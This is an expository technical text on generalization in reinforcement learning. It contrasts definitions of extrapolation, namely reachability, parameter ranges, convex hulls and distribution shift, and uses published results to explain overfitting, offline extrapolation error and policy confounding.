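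The RR test of Packer and colleagues is harder to classify, because R draws new values from a continuous interval in every episode. If the whole interval counts as the training distribution, training can come arbitrarily close to every length within it, so all of them are reachable. If only the 15,000 drawn values count, a new length is almost certainly unreachable. This matters little in practice, because with two parameters that each range over 0.5, 15,000 evenly spread draws would be only about 0.004 apart in each direction.

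The agents in this benchmark also could not observe the parameters. In Pendulum, the network received readings of the pendulum's motion but not its length or mass. Two pendulums with the same angle and speed can respond differently to the same force, so the argument of Weltevrede and colleagues does not apply to these observations. The full state, which includes the length, may be unreachable even though the agent has received the same input many times.

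An agent can therefore fail on E because the pendulum moves in ways that produce unfamiliar readings, or because familiar readings now require a different action. The success rate does not distinguish these causes. In the second case, as with an invisible swap of controls, no policy that acts only on the current readings can be right for both pendulums. Witty and colleagues class changes to the transition function as transfer learning, so under their definitions a test with hidden parameters is not a test of extrapolation.

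An agent with a memory can sometimes infer the hidden values from how the pendulum responds. RL², one of the two specialised methods that Packer and colleagues tested, works this way and also gives the network its earlier actions and rewards. Combined with A2C, it scored 99.8 percent on interpolation and 81.8 percent on extrapolation in Pendulum. In most of the other tasks, it failed to learn a working policy even on the default version.

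### The convex hull of the data

Another definition uses the geometry of the data. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them and also contains the straight line between any two of its own points. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A point x is in the hull of training points x₁, …, x_N if one can write it as a weighted average of them:

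x = w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N, with every weight at least 0 and all weights adding up to 1

Predicting at a new point is interpolation if the point lies in the convex hull of the training data and extrapolation if it lies outside. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) adopted this definition in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, and distinguished it from another usage, in which a model "interpolates" if it fits its training data with zero error.

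The hull can be much smaller than the region within all the parameter ranges. In the example with friction and gravity, the hull of the training values is a triangle with corners at (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0.5). It contains only points where friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5. Friction 0.5 with gravity 0.9 adds up to 1.4, so Kirk and colleagues' example of combinatorial interpolation lies outside the hull. (They also described combinatorial interpolation as lying within the hull, which does not fit this example.)

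Balestriero and colleagues argued that in more than about 100 dimensions, new points almost never lie in the hull of any dataset of realistic size. For example, suppose 50,000 training points have 100 coordinates each, all drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. A new point from the same distribution lies about √100 = 10 from the centre. The distances that the training points extend in the direction of the new point also follow a standard normal distribution, and the largest of 50,000 almost never exceeds 5. All the training points therefore lie on one side of a flat boundary and the new point lies on the other, so no weighted average of the training points can equal it. Yet the new point has about a 99.6 percent chance of being within the training range on every coordinate.

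Adding more data helps only very slowly. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that, for points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions, about 2^(d/2)/d training points are needed. For d = 100, that is about 11 trillion points, although this is only a rough estimate because the theorem describes the limit of large d.

The pixels of an image are far from independent, so the result for random points need not carry over to images. In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) had already tested two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), and found that every test image lay outside the hull of the training images. The farthest CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units from the hull, roughly a quarter of the hull's diameter. Yousefzadeh called this moderate extrapolation and distinguished it from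 going outside the scope of the training set, as when a shoe classifier is used to find tumours in medical scans.

One objection is that a network converts images into internal features, and the test images might lie inside the hull of the training images in that feature space. Yousefzadeh found that, for a network trained on CIFAR-10, all test images were still outside the hull in a late layer with 64 features. Balestriero and colleagues took random subsets of the 512 features of another image network. With 10 features, 90 percent of the test images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, were inside the hull. The share fell to 26 percent with 20 features and 1 percent with 30. Since such networks classify images well, Balestriero and colleagues concluded that lying outside the hull is a poor predictor of how well a model will perform.

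Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the features may lie on a curved surface with only a few dimensions. Suppose two artificial neurons respond most strongly to different values of a single quantity. As that quantity moves from one training value to another, the pair of responses follows a curve. A test value halfway between the two training values is between them on the original scale, but its pair of responses is not on the straight line between the training values' pairs of responses.

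To find the underlying dimensions, Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress the 128 features in the last hidden layer of an image classifier into a few numbers, then reconstruct the features from them. Four or eight numbers were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy nearly unchanged. At that size, the vast majority of test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 lay inside the hull of the training images, but with 16 numbers, about half did.

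The disagreement is mostly about which coordinates to use, because a nonlinear change of coordinates can move a point from outside the hull to inside it. Balestriero and colleagues had warned about this. They took the corners of a many-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others, and applied eight common methods for drawing data in two dimensions. Many corners then appeared to lie inside the hull of the others. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check shows that the compressed numbers retain what the classifier needs, but not whether the compressed space is the right place to measure the hull.

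Both sides agree that hull membership predicts performance poorly. Bonnasse-Gahot found that, in the compressed space with 16 numbers, an image's distance to the nearest training image predicted correct classification better than whether the image was inside the hull. Test images inside the hull but far from all training images were more likely to be misclassified, while those just outside it but close to a training image were likely to be classified correctly. These results come from small image classifiers, not agents that choose actions.

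Hull membership does not match reachability either. Suppose the input for the small grid has two binary entries for each cell, one for whether the agent is there and one for whether the goal is. Every board is then a corner of a many-dimensional cube, so every board the agent has not visited is outside the hull of those it has, including boards it could have reached with one more step. If the input instead gives the row and column of the agent and the goal, an unreachable board can be inside the hull. For example, if the agent has visited every cell with the goal in each of the four corners, a board with the goal in the centre is inside the hull.

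### A change of distribution

Many researchers use "extrapolation" for any test on data from a different probability distribution than the training data, and often call such a test out-of-distribution. Packer and colleagues also described extrapolation as generalisation outside the training distribution, although their metric is based on parameter ranges.

A test state can be unreachable without any change of distribution. Weltevrede and colleagues used 200 training contexts in Four Rooms and 200 test contexts with doorway layouts that did not occur in training. They counted this as in-distribution generalisation because both sets came from the same source. If the "training distribution" meant only the 200 training contexts, every test context would have probability zero and the test would be out-of-distribution. Supervised learning also defines the distribution by the source, so a new photograph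 from the same collection is in-distribution even though it is not in the training set.

The distribution can also change without producing any unreachable states. Suppose an agent always starts in the top left corner of a maze during training, with the goal in the top right, and a test starts it in the lower left. The start distribution is different, but the agent could have reached the new starting cell during training. The distribution can even change without introducing any unvisited states. If one level makes up 90 percent of training episodes and another makes up 10 percent, a test that reverses these shares has a different distribution but contains only levels the agent trained on.

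*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) applies the idea of a convex hull to whole distributions instead of single data points. Suppose an image classifier has two training sets. In one of them, an object's colour matches its label in 80 percent of cases, and in the other it does so in 90 percent. Mixing the two sets can produce any share between 80 and 90 percent, which counts as interpolation. To extrapolate, one continues along the same line with a negative weight:

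2 × 90% − 80% = 100%

2 × 80% − 90% = 70%

The paper's method trains a model to do well on the worst of these extrapolated cases, within a limit on how negative the weights may be. This favours models whose error is similar in all training sets, because their error changes little when the difference between the sets grows. Negative weights can give some outcomes a negative probability, so the calculation does not always describe a possible world. The method also covers only changes in directions in which the training sets already differ.

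### Extrapolation error in offline reinforcement learning

In offline (or batch) reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot collect more experience. The network's estimate of an action's value in a given state can be badly wrong if the dataset does not contain that action in that state, or contains too few similar cases. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) called this problem "extrapolation error" in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*.

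The error spreads through bootstrapping, because the highest estimated value in the next state may belong to an action missing from the dataset. In the small grid, the best return from a cell six moves from the goal is about 0.59, and moving down from there is worth about 0.48. Suppose the dataset contains no moves down from this cell, and the network estimates their value at 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target for the move into this cell is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 instead of 0.9 × 0.59 = 0.53. The next update spreads the error one cell further back.

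Overestimates are particularly harmful because taking the maximum picks out the actions whose values the network has estimated too high. An agent that can explore will eventually move down, get less than predicted and correct its estimate, but an offline agent never gets this correction.

Fujimoto and colleagues identified three related causes of extrapolation error. The dataset may lack cases similar to the action being evaluated. When outcomes are random, the few recorded results of an action may not reflect the true probabilities of its outcomes. Even with enough data, the network mainly fits the actions common in the dataset, while the policy may prefer others.

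They demonstrated the problem in Hopper with DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions. In one experiment, two agents learned from the same stream of experience, but only one chose the actions. The agent that learned without acting did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. In another experiment, an agent learned from a million steps taken by an expert. It overestimated the values of actions the expert had not taken, so it soon preferred those actions and failed to learn the task.

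Later work found similar problems. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing algorithms on Atari games and found that they did worse than the policy that had collected the data. The algorithms with stable value estimates did best. Jeen removed every move to the left from a maze dataset and trained agents to reach two goals. A standard method overestimated the value of the missing moves and reached neither goal, while a variant that lowered the values of actions outside the dataset reached both.

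Extrapolation error thus concerns missing actions, often in states that the dataset contains. A larger dataset from the same environment could include these actions, since some policy could have taken them, but it could not include unreachable states. A wrong value for a missing action can make the policy worse during training, including in the states it visits most, whereas a wrong value for an unreachable state does no harm until someone starts the agent there. Training targets never use the value of an unreachable state, because every next state in the dataset came from the training environment.

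### Six test cases under every definition

The table below applies all five definitions to six cases. One case comes from Weltevrede and colleagues, who trained an agent on a cross-shaped grid with a blue, green, red or magenta background and tested it with a white one. White combines full-strength red, green and blue, each of which occurred in training, so it counts as combinatorial interpolation. But it is outside the hull of the training colours, because a weighted average of them reaches full green only if all the weight is on the green background, which contains no red or blue.

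The hull depends on the coordinates. For the small grid and Four Rooms, the table assumes an input that codes each cell's contents as zeros and ones. It uses pixel colours for the cross, and mass and damping for the robot, where both also count as part of the state. The last column shows whether a wrong value in the test case could enter a training target and so cause extrapolation error in Fujimoto and colleagues' sense.

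| Test case | Reachability | Parameter ranges | Convex hull | Distribution | Extrapolation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, familiar goal, start in a cell the agent never entered | Reachable | Neither, as the goal is unchanged | Outside | Different start distribution | No |
| Small grid, familiar goal, a move missing from a fixed dataset in a cell the data contain | Reachable | Neither, as the goal is unchanged | Inside | Same start distribution | Yes |
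| Four Rooms, new doorway layout from the same random source | Unreachable | Interpolation if each doorway is within its training range | Outside | Same | No |
| Cross-shaped grid, white background | Unreachable | Combinatorial interpolation | Outside | Unclear, as the colours were a deliberate choice | No |
| Robot trained at 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual mass and damping, tested at 1.0 | Unreachable | Interpolation | Inside | Different | No |
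| The same robot, tested at 2.0 | Unreachable | Extrapolation | Outside | Different | No |

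## How failure to extrapolate differs from overfitting

When a trained agent fails in a new situation, researchers often conclude that it has overfitted. An agent overfits when it fits features of its training experience that do not hold beyond it, so that it performs better in training than in testing. The usual measure is the generalization gap:

gap = J_train(π) − J_test(π)

Here J_train is the average return of policy π in the training contexts, and J_test is its average return in the test contexts. The gap is the difference between these two scores, whereas extrapolation depends only on how well the agent does in unreachable states. An agent that does equally badly in training and testing has no gap but still fails to extrapolate.

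### Overfitting to a benchmark

*Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) is mainly about learning algorithms that suit one benchmark too well. It defines evaluation overfitting as doing well in an evaluation but not in the target distribution, the range of conditions the evaluation should represent. In the extreme case, a designer could enter an algorithm that already contains the best policy for the test environment, and it would beat every algorithm that has to learn.

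They distinguished overfitting from fitting, which means specializing in the target distribution at the expense of environments outside it. By their definitions, fitting is always desirable and overfitting never is.

To remedy this, they drew many environments at random from a distribution. In a demonstration with randomized versions of three standard tasks, they tuned agents on 25 environments and tested them on 100 others. An agent that adapted to the range of its observations did about as well as one that knew the range in advance. With a single environment, the designer could have found the range by trial and error, so adapting would have brought no advantage.

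Whiteson and colleagues thought that reinforcement learning policies were unlikely to overfit, because a simulator can produce unlimited fresh data. Later experiments showed that policies can still overfit if all the data come from a limited set of levels.

### Mazes and CoinRun

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents in small mazes with objects that gave positive or negative rewards. The best possible score was 2.1 in every maze. In the simplest kind of maze, agents scored 2.1 on their training levels, whether they had 10 or 10,000 of them. On new levels, agents trained on 10 levels scored −0.6 with a fully connected network and −0.1 with a convolutional one. With 10,000 training levels, the scores were 1.9 and 2.1.

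To measure how much the agents could memorize, the researchers then flipped the sign of each object's reward in the training levels with a probability of 50 percent. Each level kept the same flips every time it came up, so an agent could learn them only by remembering individual levels. Agents still scored 2.1 on 10 such levels and 2.0 on 1,000, but no type of network averaged more than 0.1 on the test levels. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a limit to memorization in other tasks. A model easily memorized random rewards with one training seed but not with 100, where it learned the true reward as long as there was one to learn.

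Zhang and colleagues also tested whether added randomness would reveal which agents had overfitted. They started the agents from random cells in the training mazes, or sometimes made them repeat their previous action. Scores stayed high, even for agents that failed in new mazes. Reachability explains this result well, because an agent could generally have walked to the random starting cell during training but could not have reached a new maze.

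In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues measured the gap in CoinRun, a platform game that generates each level from a random seed. The agent starts at the far left and must reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. They varied the number of training levels but gave every agent 256 million steps of experience. They compared a three-layer convolutional network with a deeper one, and repeated the experiment five times. The table shows the percentage of levels completed.

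| Training levels | Three-layer network, training | Three-layer network, test | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 99.39 | 66.58 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 99.16 | 80.25 |
| 1,000 | 95.70 | 72.51 | 97.71 | 84.84 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 97.70 | 95.87 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 98.04 | 97.77 |
| Unlimited | 90.87 | 90.04 | 98.11 | 98.29 |

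The gap took more training levels to close in a maze game where the agent saw only the 9 by 9 patch of cells around it. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99 percent of those mazes but only 87 percent of new ones. The gap disappeared with 128,000 training mazes.

### What a gap can hide

These results are several years old, but researchers still use the same design. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes training on 200 Procgen levels and testing on unseen ones as the standard protocol.

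Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, argued that a gap is hard to interpret without the score of an agent that moves at random. In the Procgen game heist, agents trained for 8 million steps had an average return of 2.88 on new levels, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 3.15 of random play. In runs of 25 million steps on the same 200 levels, the return on those levels rose to 6.94, against 3.54 for random play, but the return on new levels did not improve. (The longer runs also used more parallel copies of the game, so the number of steps may not be the only cause.)

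The way an agent picks its actions also affects its score on new levels. In another game, miner, Keshari's agents scored 5.93 on new levels when they sampled actions from their learned probabilities. The same networks scored 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, which is below the 1.17 scored by random play.

Charniak's grid gives an even clearer example of a misleading gap. After training on one instance of the game, Charniak's Q-learning agents completed every training game but only 7 percent of games with a new goal. After training on 16 instances, they completed 72 percent of training games and 5 percent of new ones. The gap fell from 93 to 67 percentage points, but only because the agents got worse at the training games. An agent moving at random would reach the goal within the 100-move limit in roughly four out of five games, so the trained agents did far worse than chance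 on new games. They usually got stuck in loops, such as moving up from one cell and back down from the next.

### The table argument

Witty and colleagues observed that earlier work treated generalization as a way to prevent overfitting, and they proposed treating it as a capability of the trained agent. Their example of an agent with a memorized table of values, described earlier, shows why this matters. Suppose the small grid always has its goal in the top left corner and its start in the top right.

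```
# # # # # # #
# G . . . A #
# . . . . . #
# . . . . . #
# . . . . . #
# . . . . . #
# # # # # # #
```

The shortest route is four moves to the left, so an agent with the best policy has four on-policy states. The other 20 reachable states are off-policy, and the 576 states with a different goal are unreachable.

Suppose all entries in the agent's table begin at zero, and it explores until Q-learning has brought its 96 entries for reachable states to the true values q\*. It then takes the three tests:

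- It passes the repetition test. In the four on-policy states, its estimates are correct and its policy is optimal, so both errors are zero.
- It passes the interpolation test for the same reason. Both errors are zero for every move in the 20 off-policy states.
- It fails the extrapolation test. Its 2,304 entries for unreachable states are still zero.

In an unreachable state, all four moves therefore have the same estimated value. If the agent breaks ties by moving left, it reaches the goal only when the goal is to its left in the same row, which is true in 46 of the 576 unreachable states. In the other 530, the agent ends up against the left wall and stays there. It correctly predicts a return of zero in those states, so it fails only the near-optimality condition.

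Witty and colleagues pointed out that only the extrapolation test supports the conclusion that this agent has not generalized. Some other measures of generalization would also fail to detect the problem. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) defines a basic measure as the difference in return between two trained policies in the same MDP, and no policy could outperform the complete table on that measure.

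The table argument assumes complete exploration, which is possible only in small environments. Korkmaz names the inability to fully explore large environments as one of the root problems that limit generalization. In a large environment, an agent's success in off-policy states is evidence of generalization if the agent did not visit those states in training.

Weltevrede and colleagues use similar reasoning in their corollary, which gives a guarantee for reachable test contexts. A policy that is optimal in every reachable state chooses a best action at every step of such a test, because the agent starts in the reachable set and cannot leave it. The reasoning does not apply to an unreachable context, because the agent starts outside that set.

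### Each failure without the other

Suppose a second agent trains on the same grid with a neural network, but explores little and soon follows only the shortest route. The correct move on this route is always left, so the network may learn to move left everywhere. A third agent learns to move towards the goal from any state. The table shows the number of states from which each agent reaches the goal.

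| Agent | On-policy (4 states) | Off-policy (20 states) | Unreachable (576 states) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete table, ties broken by moving left | 4 | 20 | 46 |
| Network that always moves left | 4 | 0 | 46 |
| Network that moves towards the goal | 4 | 20 | 576 |

The agent that always moves left has overfitted to its own trajectories. Moving left works on the route it follows but fails in every other cell, even though the agent could have reached all of them. More exploration with the same goal could correct this, because the agent would find that moving left from the bottom row never earns a reward.

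All 96 learned entries in the complete table are correct, and they stay correct in later games because the goal is part of the state. The agent fails with a new goal because it has no information about what to do in states with that goal. More exploration with the original goal would only confirm entries that are already correct.

These two agents get the same score on new goals for different reasons, so a test with only new goals would not distinguish them. A test with only the familiar goal would not distinguish the complete table from the third agent's general rule.

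Zhang and colleagues noted that too little exploration can leave an agent with a poor strategy even in training. Its training score is then low as well, so the failure looks more like underfitting than overfitting.

### Overfitting to the set of training contexts

One could object that the complete table has overfitted to its set of training contexts. It trained on a sample of one goal, does well on that goal and badly on the other 24, and would do better with a larger sample. On this view, failure to extrapolate is ordinary overfitting, with contexts in place of individual data points.

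The CoinRun results support much of this. The training and test levels came from the same source, and the gap shrank as the number of training levels grew. The improvement was also real generalization, because almost none of the test levels were reachable in training. There are about 4.3 billion possible seeds, and 16,000 training levels cover roughly one in 270,000 of them. In the small grid, by contrast, training on all 25 goals would make every state reachable, and even a table would get a perfect score.

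An agent can get more data in two ways, from more contexts or from more experience of the same ones. In ordinary supervised learning, fresh examples from the same source bring new cases, but a reinforcement learning agent can collect fresh experience indefinitely without meeting a new context. The CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels averaged 2.56 million steps on each level and still failed a third of the new levels. Further training or exploration on those 100 levels could not have produced the missing states.

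Exploration within the same contexts can still help indirectly, by removing a false pattern that would also mislead the agent elsewhere. In the cross-shaped grid of Weltevrede and colleagues, each of the four training backgrounds had its own starting position, so each colour always went with the same move on the best routes. An agent trained with PPO learned all four contexts but did not reliably reach the goal on a white background. An agent that trained from more of the reachable states saw the same colours with different best moves, and it did much better on white, even though it had never seen a white background either. Overfitting to trajectories was therefore at least part of the reason the first agent failed to extrapolate.

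The objection also assumes that the training contexts are a sample from the target distribution. This was true in CoinRun, where agents trained on an unlimited supply of standard levels had almost no generalization gap. But the coin was always at the far right in those levels. If such an agent fails when someone moves the coin, as in a later experiment, it has not overfitted to a small sample of levels. In the terms of Whiteson and colleagues, it is fit to the standard levels but may be unfit for others.

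An evaluator could argue that the target distribution should have included levels with the coin elsewhere. The failure would then count as overfitting, as would a failure in any other state the evaluator adds to the target distribution. The set of unreachable states within a given state space does not depend on the choice of target distribution.

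## Why training leaves behaviour in unreachable states undetermined

The complete table in the previous section earned the best possible return in training and then failed with almost every new goal. This is possible because an agent's training return does not depend on what it would do in unreachable states.

### The argument step by step

The argument uses the definition of reachability without a threshold, and it has four premises:

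1. Every training episode begins in a reachable state.
2. Whatever the agent does in a reachable state, the next state is also reachable.
3. Every update uses only states from these episodes. This is true of both Q-learning and REINFORCE.
4. The average training return depends only on what the policy does in reachable states.

To see why the last premise holds, let r(s, a) be the average reward for taking action a in state s, and let η(s) again be the average number of times the agent is in s during an episode. Without discounting, the average return is

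J_train(π) = Σ η(s) π(a | s) r(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. For an unreachable state, η(s) is zero under every policy, so its terms vanish whatever π(a | s) is. Discounting gives later visits less weight, but the terms for unreachable states remain zero.

Two policies that agree in every reachable state therefore earn the same training return, even if they disagree in every unreachable state. The small grid with one training goal has 576 unreachable states, with four possible moves in each. For any way of acting in the 24 reachable states, there are 4⁵⁷⁶ (about 10³⁴⁷) deterministic policies that differ only in unreachable states. Some of these policies reach every new goal by the shortest route, and others never reach one.

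This does not mean that the agent will act randomly or badly in unreachable states. It means that a high training return is not in itself a reason to expect good behaviour there. (With a positive threshold α, states that count as unreachable can still occur occasionally in training, so they can have a small effect on the return.)

### Why off-policy states are different

Policies that differ only in off-policy states can also earn the same training return. The agent that always moves left and the agent with the complete table both score perfectly in training, because neither enters the cells where they would act differently. But exploration can take an agent into those cells, and later updates make bad moves there less likely.

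Weltevrede and colleagues measured this effect in Four Rooms. They trained neural-network Q-learning agents from 40 starting states for 500,000 steps, and varied how slowly random exploration faded out. The agents kept all their experience for training. Those that explored longer chose the best move in more of the reachable states, although their training return was mostly unchanged. They also did better from new starting states within the reachable set, as the theory predicts.

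The agents that explored for longer did better in new doorway layouts too. All states in these layouts were unreachable, so the theory did not guarantee an improvement. Weltevrede and colleagues thought that more varied experience had probably given the network better internal representations.

### Shared weights and inductive bias

Training still shapes behaviour in unreachable states, because a neural network has no separate entry for each state. An update in a reachable state changes weights that also affect the output in unreachable states. Without this effect, a network could not extrapolate at all.

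Training updates change the weights to improve behaviour in reachable states, and any effect elsewhere is a by-product. A harmful by-product does not lower the reward in training. Policies that agree in all reachable states earn the same return, so inductive bias determines which one a network learns. In the small grid from the previous section, for example, a policy of always moving left and a policy of moving towards the goal both earn the maximum return. Which of them a network learns depends on how it represents the board, its initial weights, the amount of exploration and the update method.

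Developers can also supply information from outside the training environment, in which case some updates may involve more than reachable states:

- In pretraining, the network learns from other data first. A language model has usually processed an enormous variety of text before reinforcement learning begins. A prompt outside the reinforcement learning set is unreachable, but the model may have trained on similar text.
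- In data augmentation, the developer alters the agent's observations, for example by changing a background colour, and trains the network to respond in the same way. The altered inputs may show states that no policy could have produced.
- Auxiliary losses are additional training objectives, such as predicting the next observation. If they use only the agent's ordinary experience, they can change the inductive bias but provide no data from unreachable states. If they use other data, they can affect behaviour in unreachable states directly.

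The extra information in these cases comes from outside the return. With recoloured backgrounds, for example, the developer assumes that colour is irrelevant to the task. If this assumption is wrong, augmentation makes the agent worse.

### Linear control

Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, studied a problem simple enough to calculate which of many equally good solutions training will produce. The state x is a list of D numbers, and the agent chooses a control u, which is also a list of numbers. The next state is

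x′ = Ax + Bu, with u = Kx

Here A and B are fixed matrices that describe the system. The controller K is a matrix that policy gradient adjusts, starting from all zeros. The cost of an episode is the sum of the squared lengths of the states from step 0 to step H, so the best controller brings the state to zero in one step.

Suppose D is 2 and every training episode starts in the state e₁ = (1, 0). A controller has the lowest possible training cost exactly when it sends e₁ to zero in one step, that is, when (A + BK)e₁ = 0. This condition fixes the first column of K. The second column, which determines the control in the state e₂ = (0, 1), can contain any numbers. Infinitely many controllers therefore have the lowest training cost, and their controls in e₂ can differ by any amount.

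In the simplest system, A and B are both the identity matrix, so the state stays where it is unless the controller acts. Training starts from e₁ with a controller that does nothing, so the state remains at e₁. The gradient only changes the response to directions the state has visited, so later episodes stay on the same line. The learned controller cancels e₁ but outputs zero at e₂. If an episode starts at e₂, the state never decays. With H = 10, the cost is 11, while the best possible cost is 1.

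In another system, A is a cyclic shift, which moves e₁ to e₂ and e₂ back to e₁. Training again starts only from e₁, but the first episode alternates between e₁ and e₂, so the gradient also corrects the response to e₂. With B as the identity matrix and the step size from the proof (1/60 for D = 2 and H = 10), a single update produces a controller that sends e₁ to zero and e₂ to (1/6, 0). The squared error from e₂ is 1/36, or about 0.028, whereas a controller that did nothing in e₂ would have an error of 1. In general, Razin and colleagues proved that this relative error is at most

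4(D − 1)² / (H + D)²

The bound approaches zero as episodes get longer.

The theorem concerns directions that training did not visit, rather than unreachable states. In both systems, a suitable controller could move the state from e₁ to e₂, so e₂ is reachable. In the successful case, training episodes passed through e₂, although none began there. The result therefore does not show that policy gradient works in states unlike any that occurred in training.

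A similar system can include states that are truly unreachable. Let x₁ be a boat's distance from its course and x₂ the strength of a constant current:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + u, x₂′ = x₂, with u = k₁x₁ + k₂x₂

Suppose the cost counts only the distance from the course and training never includes a current. No control can create a current, so exploration cannot help. The lowest training cost requires k₁ = −1, but k₂ has no effect on the training cost. Part of the theorem covers this system too, and implies that k₂ stays at its initial value of zero. In a current of strength 1, the boat would then be 1 unit off course at every step after the first. With k₂ = −1 it would stay on course, and with k₂ = 5 it would be 6 units off.

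Razin and colleagues also found that an inductive bias seen in supervised learning does not hold for this problem. When many linear predictors fit the data equally well, gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest weights (measured by the sum of their squares). Among the controllers with the lowest training cost, the one with the smallest weights applies no control in directions orthogonal to the initial states used in training. In the cyclic system, policy gradient found a controller with larger weights.

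Experiments with neural networks gave similar results. Razin and colleagues trained controllers to balance a simulated pendulum and to hold a quadcopter at a target position. The untrained networks output almost nothing, so both systems fell at first and passed through lower states. After training, the controllers worked almost perfectly from new starting states below those used in training. They also trained controllers with an added harmful objective for the new starting states, and these performed well from the training states but steered to the wrong place from the new ones.

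### Misleading cues on the best routes

The cross-shaped grid from the previous section shows how a network can learn a rule that works only in training. The goal is in the centre, and the agent can be at the end of any of the four arms. Each of the four training backgrounds has its own starting arm. The table compares the states on the best routes with all reachable states, excluding the goal.

| Training data | States | Best moves for each colour | States where a rule based only on colour can be right |
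|---|---|---|---|
| Best routes only | 4 | One | 4 of 4 |
| All reachable states | 16 | Four, equally often | 4 of 16 |

A rule based only on colour therefore works on the best routes but not in all reachable states, and it is useless on a white background. Weltevrede and colleagues likened training on the additional states to data augmentation, because the agent sees the same position on several backgrounds.

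Even training on every reachable state does not determine what the agent will do on a white background. For example, the agent could learn to choose its action by position on the four familiar backgrounds and always move up on any other. This rule is correct in all 16 reachable states but wrong in three of the four white ones. The agent with broader training did better on white, presumably because its network could learn a general position rule more easily than this one.

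Exploration can also introduce false patterns. In Q-learning, the target for an exploratory move may depend on a poor estimate for an action the agent has rarely tried, a problem related to extrapolation error in offline learning. To fit a wrong target, the network may have to use an accidental combination of colour and position. When Weltevrede and colleagues added random moves to an agent's training data in Four Rooms, the agent's value estimates became less accurate on average, but its return in unreachable test contexts still improved slightly. They designed Explore-Go to broaden the training data while keeping the targets accurate.

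### Policy confounding

In the coloured cross, the experimenters paired each colour with a starting position. An agent can also create a misleading pattern through its own behaviour. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) called this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*.

In one of their mazes, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must then reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The reward is 1 for the correct goal, -1 for the wrong one, and -0.1 for every step. The agent can remember the signal, and at first it needs to. Once it has learned to take the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, its position reveals which signal it saw. It can then forget the signal without losing any reward.

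To test this, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which pushed the agent from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO, a policy gradient method, often went to the wrong goal. Their return in the icy maze rose early in training, then fell as they settled on their preferred paths.

Formally, a summary of the state is confounded if the rewards or next states that follow it under the policy differ from those that would follow if someone intervened to set the summary to the same value. For example, under the learned policy, the agent reaches the green goal only after a green signal, so being there always earns 1. If an experimenter placed the agent at the green goal regardless of the signal, the reward could be 1 or −1.

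A table with a separate entry for each state does not have this problem, because it cannot merge states that differ only in the signal. A network can ignore a feature that is no longer useful, which helps it generalize when the feature really is irrelevant but causes failures when the feature matters elsewhere.

More varied experience often helped. Deep Q-learning agents that trained on their last 100,000 steps handled the icy maze well, while agents that kept only the last 10,000 got worse over time. The smaller memory was enough if the agent kept making 10 percent of its moves at random. PPO also stopped deteriorating in the icy maze when random moves replaced 20 percent of its actions. This noise was not enough in another task, where the agent had to collect a key before opening a door.

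These tests used situations that could also have occurred in the original maze, so they mainly concern off-policy states. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up paper, distinguishes generalization to other trajectories in the same environment from generalization to an environment with different observations, rewards or rules. But an agent that has stopped using an important feature can fail in unreachable states for the same reason. In the Four Rooms experiment, more varied experience of the training contexts improved performance from both reachable and unreachable starting states.

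### Uncertainty about an unseen context

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argued in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that always choosing the same action in a given state can be a mistake in a new context.

In one example, a robot must find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which succeeds 95 percent of the time, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so using the map earns the highest return. In new zoos, it may misread some of the maps. If it reads fewer than 95 percent correctly, looking through the windows is better, even though that was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

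The map contains all the information the robot needs, so the task is fully observable in the usual sense. But the robot has not seen enough maps to know how to read a new one, so the location of the otters is effectively hidden. Ghosh and colleagues formalized this as an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable MDP, is one in which the agent receives only part of the state, and "epistemic" refers to uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge.

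The process begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each MDP that might be the true environment. The training data then update these probabilities according to Bayes' rule. At the start of each episode, the process draws one environment M from the updated distribution. The full state of the process is (M, s), where s is the current state within M, but the agent observes only s. If the prior correctly describes how the true environment arose, a policy's average return in this process equals its expected return at test time.

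The training data can only rule out environments that differ from the true one in reachable states. The probabilities of the remaining environments depend on the prior, which has to specify how familiar contexts relate to new ones. The framework makes these assumptions behind extrapolation explicit, but it cannot derive them from the training data.

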